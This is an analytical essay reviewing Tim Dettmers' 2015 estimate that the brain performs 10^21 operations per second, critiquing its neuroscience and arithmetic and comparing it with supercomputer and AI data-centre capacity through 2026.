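# Tim Dettmers' 2015 essay "The Brain vs Deep Learning" and its singularity forecast

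## What the essay argues and how it reaches 10^21 operations per second

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, an essay published on his blog on 27 July 2015, machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimates that the human brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second. He compares that figure with the speed of supercomputers and concludes that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans improve themselves and technological change accelerates beyond human control.

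In 2015 Dettmers had not yet begun a PhD, but he had already built systems that train neural networks on clusters of graphics processors. He later became known for methods for running large language models cheaply.

### The forecast he set out to correct

Dettmers was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* places the singularity around 2045, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Singularity Is Far*. In Dettmers' account, Kurzweil extrapolates the exponential growth of computing power and finds that it reaches an estimate of the brain's computing power around 2020. Kurzweil allows roughly another decade for software, since programmers need fast machines before they can work out what to run on them, so he expects strong AI (human-level intelligence or better) around 2030.

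Dettmers estimates the brain's computing speed from the number of neurons, the number of synapses on each, and how often neurons fire. Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and an adult has about 86 billion. A neuron fires when it sends an electrical pulse down its axon, a fibre that ends in many small terminals. There the pulse releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap to the next neuron at a junction called a synapse. Dettmers puts the firing rate at about 200 times per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives the number of synaptic events per second. If each event stands for one FLOP, an arithmetic operation on two numbers with fractional parts, the result is also the brain's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the same unit in its own study of the brain, and thought 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not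 to be enough for human-level performance.

Dettmers thinks this way of counting was acceptable a few decades ago but is now badly out of date. He writes that Kurzweil relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, so people in 2005 had about 0.098% of the knowledge they had in 2015. He gives no source for the doubling time and adds that it was nearer two years in 2005. If it had stayed at two years, the figure would be about 3%. More importantly, a field can learn a great deal without changing its estimate of the brain's computing power. His better argument is about particular discoveries, above all that dendrites, the branching extensions through which a neuron receives most of its signals, do some processing of their own. He says this alone raises the brain's complexity by several orders of magnitude.

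Researchers had already simulated large networks of neurons and matched the simulated activity to recordings from real brains. Dettmers thinks we can learn little about AI from such a match, because nobody can tell what the simulated activity means. He would be impressed by a simulated visual system that did well on standard image-recognition tests.

### The argument

Put as premises, the essay comes to this:

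1. One can count the brain's computing power from its biology.
2. The count is a lower bound, because it omits processes that matter.
3. A machine with human-level intelligence will need about as much computing power as the brain has.
4. Supercomputers will not supply that much until about 2080.

Most of the essay covers the neuron model and the calculation, which support the first two premises. To support the fourth, Dettmers projects supercomputer speeds at several growth rates and favours the slowest.

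He gives no numbers for the third point. He calls the idea that better algorithms could manage with less computation "rather arrogant", given that nobody knows how the brain learns. He also argues from evolution that each species has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can feed, and that humans could feed more only because they learned to cook. An organ that needs so much energy, he reasons, must have been under severe pressure to waste nothing. He adds that the brain has many hundreds of types of neuron, and that the same circuits appear in species whose common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago, which he takes as a sign that evolution found the best design for the job. I think the argument has some force for energy use but less for arithmetic, since an operation that is easy for a cell may be hard for a chip, and vice versa.

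Dettmers considers the objection that aeroplanes fly well without copying birds, a version of which he attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. He concedes that it has "some truth in it", but says that engineers still have to decide where to stop simplifying, even if they need not copy everything. He also complains that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms will come, since only building one would settle the matter. A single machine that matched people on far less compute would, however, refute his own premise.

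Dettmers explained the further step from brain-level hardware to the singularity only when a reader, Scott LeGrand, suggested that an octopus-level intelligence might be enough to cause trouble. Dettmers answered that a runaway process needs machines that understand many fields and can teach one another. He argued that an octopus that had mastered physics would still lack the engineering, metallurgy and politics to protect itself from sharks, and that any intelligence below human level would remain a tool.

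### A neuron as a convolutional network

To count the brain's operations, Dettmers follows a signal from when one neuron releases its neurotransmitters to when the next neuron does the same. For each stage, he names a counterpart in a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters of learned weights over its input. Convolutional networks were the leading method of image recognition in 2015.

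Dettmers' framework is the linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model, which filters a neuron's input, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and generates spikes at random at the resulting rate. He uses an extended version, with filters in the dendrites as well as in the cell body. He says other models would also have worked, and that he chose this one mainly because it closely resembles deep learning. That choice somewhat weakens his later conclusion that the similarity gives "strong reason to believe" deep learning is on the right path.

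How much of the signal crosses a synapse depends on how much neurotransmitter the first neuron releases and how many matching receptors the second one has. Dettmers multiplies these two quantities for each synapse and adds up the products. A fully connected layer of a neural network performs the same calculation when it multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights.

Next, the receptors open channels, and charged particles flow in and spread along the dendrites. Dettmers treats this diffusion as a convolution in which the dendrites and their branches set the size of the filter. If enough charge builds up in one place, the dendrite produces its own electrical discharge, called a dendritic spike, which may or may not make the whole neuron fire. The spike opens further channels and amplifies the signal in neighbouring branches. He compares this to max-pooling, the step in which a convolutional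 network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. He admits the match is loose, because the spike amplifies neighbouring signals while max-pooling overwrites neighbouring values.

Dettmers also claims that dendritic spikes and max-pooling have similar functions, because dendritic spikes in the visual system are sensitive to an object's orientation. But networks use max-pooling to become less sensitive to small rotations and shifts. We would expect a filter to be sensitive to orientation, so the finding fits his comparison with convolution better than his comparison with pooling.

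A nonlinear function then reduces each dendrite's input to one number, a momentary firing rate. For Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, Dettmers compares this function to max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The cell body applies one more filter, which operates only over time.

A neuron that has reached its threshold sometimes fails to fire, for instance because it has just fired. The LNP model represents this with a Poisson distribution. In Dettmers' illustration, a draw of 0 means the neuron fires at once, and a draw of 2 means it stays silent for two cycles. With his mean of 0.5, the neuron would fire at once about 61% of the time. The counterpart in deep learning is dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

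Dettmers finds two rounds of filtering, a nonlinearity, and a form of dropout in a single neuron, so he declares that it "already implements a convolutional net". He later agreed with a reader that one filter per neuron was the better interpretation.

Dettmers' choice to model diffusion with convolution affects the final number more than his analogies do. Ordinary brain simulations describe diffusion with differential equations and solve them by Euler's method, which advances in small steps and takes little computation. Dettmers knows this, and says the method is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He prefers convolution, which he calls "a very computationally complex operation", because a network can learn the weights of a convolution and so store something like memories. The 10^21 figure therefore depends on one particular way of modelling a neuron, and he knew of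 another that needs less computation.

### Five time steps

Charge lingers in a dendrite, so the filters need a length in time as well as in space. Dettmers finds no biological figure he trusts for that length, so he turns to psychology. People take in some information from an image unconsciously within about 20 milliseconds, but need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably. At the ordinary video rate of 30 frames per second, that recognition time is 2.4 to 6 frames. He sets the length at five frames "to make calculations easier".

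The choice of five time steps fits poorly with the rest of the estimate. Five video frames last 167 milliseconds, but Dettmers repeats the calculation 200 times a second, so five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. To span 80 to 200 milliseconds, he would need 16 to 40 steps. Because the number of steps enters the estimate twice, the total would rise by a factor of between 10 and 64. Keeping five steps but running the calculation at 30 steps per second would instead cut the total to less than a sixth. The recognition times also describe the whole visual system, and a single neuron need not retain its input for that long.

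### The sum

Dettmers published his formula as an image, but a reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote it out in the comments with a label on each term:

8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21

| Term | Value | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses per neuron × time steps | 10,000 × 5 | 50,000 input values |
| Branches per dendrite × dendrites × time steps | 5 × 50 × 5 | 62.5 million operations per neuron per firing |
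| Firings per second | 200 | 1.25×10^10 operations per neuron per second |
| Neurons | 8.6×10^10 | 1.075×10^21 operations per second |

Muranushi assigned the first 5 to the filter in the cell body, but in Dettmers' text it is the time dimension of the input. The product is the same either way.

The second row of the table makes the number so large. When a reader, Herbert, asked why he multiplies the inputs by the branches, Dettmers gave the standard rule for the number of operations in a convolution. If the input has N × M values and the filter has n × m weights, the number of operations grows as N × M × n × m, because every weight is multiplied by every input value. This rule doesn't settle whether a synapse on one dendrite has to interact with every branch of every other dendrite, which readers disputed.

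With the same inputs, a count in Kurzweil's style would multiply neurons by synapses by firings and give 1.72×10^17 operations per second. Dettmers multiplies that by another 6,250, which is 250 for the branches times 25 for the two sets of time steps.

Near the start of the essay, Dettmers lists about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites for an adult brain, but his calculation implies 860 trillion synapses and 4.3 trillion dendrites. With the listed totals, his formula gives about 9×10^17 operations per second, less than a thousandth of his 10^21 estimate. The 10 trillion figure is probably a mistake, since he also says neurons in the cerebrum have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each. He gives no similar support for his average of 50 dendrites per neuron.

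An average also obscures large differences between neurons. Dettmers calculates the operations per firing for two types in the cerebellum. Granule cells are tiny and make up 50 of the 86 billion neurons. Each has about 15 inputs and four dendrites with three branches each, so one firing takes (15 × 5) × (3 × 4 × 5), or 4,500 operations. A Purkinje cell has about 100,000 inputs and 1,000 dendrites, for which he uses a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, and one firing requires 25 billion operations. There are only about 100 million Purkinje cells, or one neuron in 860. At 200 firings a second, they would still account for 5×10^20 FLOP/s, nearly half the headline figure, while all the granule cells together would add less than a ten-thousandth of that. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the multiplication is right for Purkinje cells.

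### What the sum leaves out

Dettmers calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out many features of the brain. One is the pulse that travels back into a neuron's dendrites when the neuron fires. He thinks this and a similar reflection within the axon, also omitted, might almost double the total. He also leaves out processing in the axon terminals and in the dendritic spines (the small knobs on which synapses sit), the shape of the dendritic tree, direct electrical connections between neurons, and synapses in unusual places.

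Dettmers is more interested in the chemical processes that the estimate leaves out. A neurotransmitter can set off a cascade in which one protein activates another, and the cascade may end with new receptors at the synapse or a gene switched on in the nucleus. He compares a neuron to a programmer who finds, downloads and installs a software library to solve a problem. He also says that neurons change their genome daily to suit the task. When a reader asked for evidence, he cited a paper that he said was more about methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, than about changes to the genome itself. The estimate also leaves out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

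Dettmers leaves out some processes because they are too complex or too specialised, and others because the data would not support a mathematical model. These omissions make his figure a lower bound only if the terms he includes are not too high, and he concedes that 100,000 synapses for a Purkinje cell "might be a slight overestimate". It is also unclear how much the chemistry would add. He says it responds to demands that last from minutes to hours, and a slow process adds little to a rate per second unless each step takes very many operations.

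The sum also leaves out learning. It covers only the passage of signals forward through the brain, and Dettmers counts no operations for changing the synapses because nobody knows how the brain does it. He planned a second part on the brain's regions and their connections and a third on memory and learning. When a reader asked for them, he replied that he might write them once he had started his PhD. In July 2026 the neuroscience category of his blog still listed only Part I, so he seems never to have published the sequels.

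## Does neuroscience support the figure?

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published a critique of the arithmetic behind 10^21. He accepted the 86 billion neurons and the 200 calculations per second, and did not dispute the 10,000 synapses per neuron, although he had seen lower counts. He objected to how Dettmers combined these numbers.

### Adding instead of multiplying

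Dettmers' formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of every dendrite, for each of 25 combinations of recent moments. Byrnes saw no reason for most of these pairings, since the synapse is usually on a different branch from the one it is paired with, and often on a different dendrite. If its activity affects a distant dendrite, the calculation for that dendrite needs only a summary, such as whether the first dendrite is spiking. A program can compute that summary once and reuse it. The amount of computation then grows with the number of synapses plus the number of branches, instead of their product.

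He dealt with time in a similar way. A program can store a few quantities that describe the neuron's present state, and update them at each step from their old values and the new input. It doesn't have to go back over the last five moments. Finally, most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, and Byrnes took off roughly another factor of ten for skipping them. With Dettmers' own inputs, the corrections work out like this:

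| Change | Operations per neuron per step | Whole brain, operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original formula | 62.5 million | 1.075×10^21 |
| Add synapses and branches | 256,250 | 4.4×10^18 |
| Keep a running state | 10,250 | 1.8×10^17 |
| Skip inactive synapses | about 1,000 | 1.8×10^16 |

The reduction is about 60,000-fold, though Byrnes put it at roughly 50,000. He asked readers not to call the result his estimate of the brain, because he was only disputing one number and had no alternative to offer. He also said he had never simulated a neuron. In a note added in December 2025, he said he no longer endorsed many details in the opening part of his critique but was more confident than ever in the part about the arithmetic.

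Herbert, the reader who had asked about the multiplication, had already raised some of this in the comments under the essay. He pointed out that a synapse stays in one place and directly affects the voltage only there. Dettmers conceded that this was "problematic in my model". He said that a continuous model of diffusion would avoid the problem, but that he couldn't compare one with deep learning, which works in discrete steps. "It is ugly", he wrote, though he still thought the approximation fair. His reply explains why he wanted a convolution, but it gives no biological reason to think that a neuron needs so many operations. The difference is greatest for Purkinje cells, which supply nearly half of the original total. With Byrnes' first two corrections, a Purkinje cell with 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches needs 110,000 operations per step instead of 25 billion.

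Another reader, Rick, pointed out that a neuron in the visual cortex responds to only one part of the visual field, so it is more like a single filter at a single position than a whole convolutional network. Dettmers accepted the comparison to a single filter and said the point "would change my estimate", but did not recalculate. If the filter also stays in one position, as Rick suggested, it needs only one multiplication per input value. That would reduce the 62.5 million operations to 50,000 and the whole-brain figure to 8.6×10^17.

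Takayuki Muranushi, who had written out the formula, proposed a smaller correction. He still multiplied synapses by branches but added the time steps instead of multiplying by them, which gave 4.4×10^19. Another reader replied that this works only for filters that can be split into separate parts. Dettmers promised to look into the consequences and update the maths, but the essay still gives 1.075×10^21.

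### Synapses, dendrites and firing rates

Some of the essay's biological inputs are better supported than others. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He cites a count of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons, which supports the essay's figure. Most estimates he found put the average neuron at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and the whole brain at 10^14 to 10^15. Dettmers' average of 10,000 synapses per neuron is at the top of the range.

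The totals listed near the start of his essay are far lower and imply only 116 synapses and 3.5 dendrites per neuron. They can't be right, because his 100 million Purkinje cells, at 100,000 synapses each, would alone account for the entire listed total of ten trillion synapses.

His average of 10,000 synapses per neuron is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the cell types. Granule cells are more than half of all neurons and have only about 15 inputs each. To bring the average up to 10,000, every neuron that is neither a granule cell nor a Purkinje cell would need about 24,000 synapses, but he gives 5,000 to 15,000 for neurons in the cerebrum. If a quarter of all neurons are in the cerebrum and have 10,000 synapses each, adding the granule and Purkinje cells brings the total to about 2.3×10^14, or 2,600 per neuron. According to Carlsmith, the research group AI Impacts found a similar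 total of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14. Using 2,600 synapses per neuron instead of 10,000 would lower the 10^21 figure about fourfold.

The average of 50 dendrites has the same problem. Granule cells have about four, so the remaining neurons would need more than 100 each to bring the average to 50.

The firing rate is a bigger problem. In MrMind's *Open Thread, Jul. 27* (2015), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, a user called jacob_cannell objected that neurons fire less than once a second on average, not 200 times. The measurements Carlsmith collected mostly support this objection. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10. Even these rates may be too high, because the usual methods tend to miss less active neurons.

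The brain's energy use gives an independent check on firing rates. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, Lennie got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

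A figure of 200 per second is too high by a factor of at least a hundred if it means an average firing rate. Byrnes read it more charitably, as 200 simulation steps per second, each lasting five milliseconds, and thought that was about right. But at one spike per second, a synapse receives a signal in only one of every 200 steps. Skipping the steps without a spike would largely duplicate Byrnes' factor-of-ten reduction for inactive synapses, so we shouldn't apply both in full.

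The LessWrong commenter also thought it absurd to give the cerebellum more computing power than the cortex, which has more synapses. Dettmers had written that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation. He reached that conclusion by multiplying synapses by branches, which assigns an enormous amount of computation to Purkinje cells. Adding them instead, with his own inputs, gives the cerebellum's granule and Purkinje cells only about a twentieth as many operations as the cerebrum's neurons.

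### Networks fitted to single neurons

The best support for Dettmers' figure comes from later attempts to reproduce a neuron with an artificial network. Beniaguev and colleagues started from a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex. They fed random signals to the modeled cell's synapses and trained a convolutional network to predict the cell's voltage and firing at each millisecond. Carlsmith describes their 2020 version, which had seven layers of 128 channels each. The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting firing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

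In the version published in 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a network needed five to eight layers to fit the simulated cell well. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a dendrite respond in a strongly nonlinear way. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Dettmers had compared a neuron to a network with two convolutional layers, so he had been cautious in this respect.

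Estimates of the computation needed per neuron also seem to support Dettmers' figure. Carlsmith puts this network and two models of cells in the retina at somewhere between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Dettmers' formula implies 1.25×10^10. If all 86 billion neurons needed the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would need 8.6×10^20 FLOP/s, which is close to what Dettmers estimated by a different method.

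However, a network that fits a neuron only shows that a network of that size is enough. In 2023 Spieler and colleagues fitted the same simulated cell with the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, a model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the convolutional network had needed millions. The ELM neuron keeps a small set of slowly fading internal values and updates them as signals arrive. This is the kind of running state that Byrnes had proposed, and here it replaced a long window of past inputs.

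If each of 10,000 parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the ELM neuron needs about 2×10^7 FLOP/s. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, about 1/600 of Dettmers' figure. Even this is probably too high, since most neurons are tiny granule cells with far fewer inputs than a large pyramidal cell.

Simpler models can also do well. Carlsmith reports that Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of a simulated pyramidal cell from a different layer, given realistic inputs, with over 90% accuracy. Their model added up the inputs and applied a single nonlinear function to the total.

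All three groups were imitating a simulation of a neuron, and the simulation may leave out something important. Nobody can record or stimulate all of a real neuron's synapses at once, so it's hard to know what inputs it normally receives or how it would respond to unusual ones. The experiments support Dettmers' belief that dendrites do more than pass signals along, but not his estimate of how much computation this adds.

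### Four ways to estimate the brain's needs

Carlsmith tried to find out how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform, given the right software. He considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** estimate the cost of modelling the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- **Functional:** take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up to the whole.
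- **Limit:** use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling.
- **Communication:** use the amount of information that moves around the brain as a guide to its computing capacity.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. The simplest model adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP per spike. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, partly because one researcher had allotted 40 to modeling how a synapse's response rises and fades. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

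A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple standard model takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. Even this fairly realistic model, applied to every neuron, would need a ten-thousandth of Dettmers' estimate.

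The functional method gives mixed results. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain. Some estimates based on recent neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, but Carlsmith considers them especially weak evidence. He gives the whole method less weight, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. For the communication method, he cites an AI Impacts estimate of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, which he did not check.

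Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range, that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgements. He trained as a philosopher, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

Other estimates are much higher. In an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), participants favoured a level of detail that would need somewhere between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. In 2005 Kurzweil gave 10^19 as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal at a synapse to cover nonlinear effects in the dendrites, so Dettmers was wrong to suggest that Kurzweil's method could not account for what dendrites do.

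Dettmers also believed that protein cascades and gene regulation would make the true figure far higher than his own. Carlsmith has a good reason to doubt this. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry. But it is hard to know when a model has got them right. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. This difficulty is a reason to distrust any precise figure, high or low.

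### What 20 watts allows

Landauer's principle provides a check that doesn't depend on how neurons work. Under this principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 2.97×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most roughly 7×10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith quotes a higher limit of 1.6×10^22 from Anders Sandberg, who used a smaller energy per erasure.

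The limit is only about six times Dettmers' figure, and it applies to bit erasures rather than FLOPs. An ordinary chip erases many bits per FLOP. If each FLOP erased only eight bits, the precision Carlsmith guesses would be adequate for a synapse, the limit would fall to about 8×10^20 FLOP/s, below what Dettmers calls a lower bound. But a computer can in principle do arithmetic without erasing anything, and a physical process that erases very little may still take many FLOPs to simulate. The limit alone therefore can't refute 10^21.

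The thermodynamic limit is more informative if we know how close the brain comes to it. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues, who estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If that range holds throughout, the brain handles very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. Neurons would have to work far closer to the limit for the brain to physically perform as many operations as Dettmers estimates.

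When a reader suggested estimating the brain's computing power from its energy use, Dettmers said this could give very good estimates. Another reader, dirk bruere, then calculated an upper limit of around 10^22 and expected the real number to be several orders of magnitude lower. Dettmers did not reply to that comment.

### From a brain to a machine

Even if we knew exactly how much computation it takes to simulate a brain, we wouldn't know how much an AI needs. A reader called Anton illustrated this with transistors. Physicists have models of how current flows through a transistor that take a great deal of computation to run. If we multiplied that amount by the number of transistors in a processor, we would get an enormous number that had nothing to do with how fast the processor computes. Similarly, the computation needed to model a neuron in detail may be a poor guide to how much useful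 computing the neuron does.

Dettmers called this "a good point" and "quite right", but replied that apparently useless processing may still matter. Engineers can remove 90% of a trained deep learning network's parameters without loss, but he thought the network had to pass through the useless states to reach the useful ones, and that the brain might do something similar. This is a reasonable point about learning, but his estimate leaves learning out. For the processing the estimate does include, his example weakens his case, because the trained network runs just as well with a tenth of its parameters.

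Byrnes gave the example of producing a rhythm. Animals do this with circuits of neurons so complicated that they have baffled neuroscientists for generations, whereas a programmer can write a sine function in one line.

A brain simulation shows how much computation would be enough, but Dettmers' forecast requires a minimum. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an old brick bridge across a river. By counting its bricks, we can learn how many are enough for a bridge there, but not whether a better design would need far fewer. The sufficient and minimum amounts of computation could be close for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected the brain to be nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks and to use most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

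If Christiano is right, Dettmers' argument from evolution becomes more important. Dettmers told one reader that natural selection favors genes that improve fitness by less than 1%, and challenged him to show that evolution was not an optimal strategy. But selection can only improve on what is already there. Another reader, Adamant-ish, compared the brain to a program written in a slow language and running on the smallest machine that can handle it. The close fit between program and machine doesn't rule out a faster program.

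Dettmers also dismissed the hope for better algorithms as unfalsifiable. Tor Økland Barstad replied that even if we can't be sure such algorithms will come, we aren't justified in being confident that they won't. Dettmers' forecast depends on that confidence, because with better algorithms, AI could require less computing power than he estimates for the brain.

When readers pressed him, Dettmers admitted that some of his opinions were "a bit extreme and even arrogant", and told one of them, William, that systems much more efficient than the brain were "very much possible". He still compared computers with the brain because it was the only working example, and said he could not compare them with "phantoms which do not exist". That was a fair reason to start from the brain in 2015, but it makes his figure a reference point and no longer a lower bound.

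## The hardware forecast and the record since 2015

To turn 10^21 operations per second into a date, Dettmers needed to know how fast the best computers already were and how quickly they were improving. Both depend on how one measures speed.

### HPCG and LINPACK

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on the LINPACK benchmark, which solves a large, dense system of linear equations. A computer running LINPACK can do many calculations with each number it fetches from memory, so its processors rarely wait for data. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a system in which most coefficients are zero. The computer does only a few calculations with each number it fetches, so its score depends mostly on how fast it moves data.

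Dettmers thought LINPACK rewarded computers with little practical use. His example was China's Tianhe-2, the LINPACK leader in 2015, which ran at about a third of its capacity because electricity was expensive and its unusual hardware needed new software. Tianhe-2 scored 33.86 petaflops on LINPACK (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) but 0.58 on HPCG, and he used the lower figure.

He thought even that was far too generous for deep learning. Computers that train a network together must keep exchanging updated weights, and he warned that slow connections between them could make a large supercomputer train more slowly than a desktop.

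### From 0.58 petaflops to 2078

Going from 0.58 petaflops to 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s takes just under 21 doublings. Dettmers gave three dates. The table adds the usual version of Moore's law and the HPCG score each growth rate implies for November 2026.

| Doubling time | Brain's speed reached | Implied top HPCG score, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1.05 years (Dettmers' "Moore's Law") | 2037 | about 1,000 petaflops |
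| 1.8 years (his average for the last 60 years) | 2053 | 45 petaflops |
| 2 years (the usual Moore's law) | 2057 | 29 petaflops |
| 3 years (his preferred rate) | 2078 | 7.9 petaflops |

The first date is a mistake or an unusual reading of Moore's law, which normally means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. To fit 21 doublings between 2015 and 2037, computers would have to double in speed about once a year.

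Dettmers preferred a doubling time of three years because network bandwidth doubled at about that rate and he expected it to become the bottleneck. He also considered his brain estimate too low and HPCG too generous, so he settled on "after the year 2080" and thought a date beyond 2100 might be close to correct. He later told a reader that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what humans can do, would take at least a century at current rates of progress.

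### Supercomputers since 2015

In November 2026 the Chinese supercomputer LineShine led both rankings, with 22.00 petaflops on HPCG and 2,198 on LINPACK, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its HPCG score is 38 times Tianhe-2's. Since the essay's publication, the top HPCG score has doubled about every 2.2 years, faster than Dettmers expected but slower than his two other rates. If that average continued, it would reach his brain estimate in about 2060.

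Most of this growth came early, however. Japan's Fugaku had reached 16.00 petaflops by November 2020, and LineShine is only 38% faster. At the pace since 2020, one doubling would take about 13 years, which is far slower than even Dettmers' slowest rate.

The top LINPACK score has risen 65-fold since 2015, doubling about every 1.9 years. At that rate, the forecast date would be 2044. Tianhe-2's HPCG score was 1.7% of its LINPACK score. The ratio is about 1% for LineShine and the second-placed El Capitan, based on the scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Dettmers was right that arithmetic would improve faster than the movement of data.

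The ranking has also become a poor guide to what people are building. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the combined LINPACK performance of all 500 had grown by 4.4% in six months. The list's organisers said growth had moved to "AI factories". Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, likewise attributes the slowdown to AI data centres buying up the new hardware.

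### The largest AI data centres

The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI. NVIDIA's published peak for the H100 is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. These are dense rates, calculated without assuming that the chip can skip zeros.

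The newer Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching Dettmers' 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s would take about 430,000 of them. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Its eight buildings hold 400,000, enough for a peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s, slightly below Dettmers' figure.

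Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in late November 2026, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 1.46×10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The largest site in May had about 760,000, so a single site probably passed Dettmers' estimate in the second half of 2026. That is 11 years before his earliest date and 52 before the one he preferred. At 8-bit precision, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed it in March. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

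The margin at Colossus 2 is only 36%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a power estimate about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the compute figures can't be very precise either. But a single site hardly matters to a forecast of 2078. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a combined 16-bit peak 18 times Dettmers' figure.

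### Peak and sustained speed

A chip reaches its peak rate only if it is never idle. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine sustains about 80% of its theoretical peak on LINPACK. AI training usually sustains a much smaller share. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov quotes Meta as reporting 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU when training its Llama 4 Behemoth model in 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. That is about 20% of an H100's peak.

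At the same rate per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 would sustain about 5.8×10^20 FLOP/s, just over half of Dettmers' estimate. At 20% of its 16-bit peak, it would sustain about a quarter of the estimate. A site would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to reach the estimate in 8-bit training, and Epoch AI projects a site with 3.5 million for November 2027. These figures also assume that the whole site works on one job, but operators often split a site among several.

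LINPACK and HPCG both use 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up four times as much memory as in 16-bit. An H100 does about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Dettmers later helped make low precision practical, and he recalls in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that NVIDIA eventually built his research findings into its Blackwell hardware.

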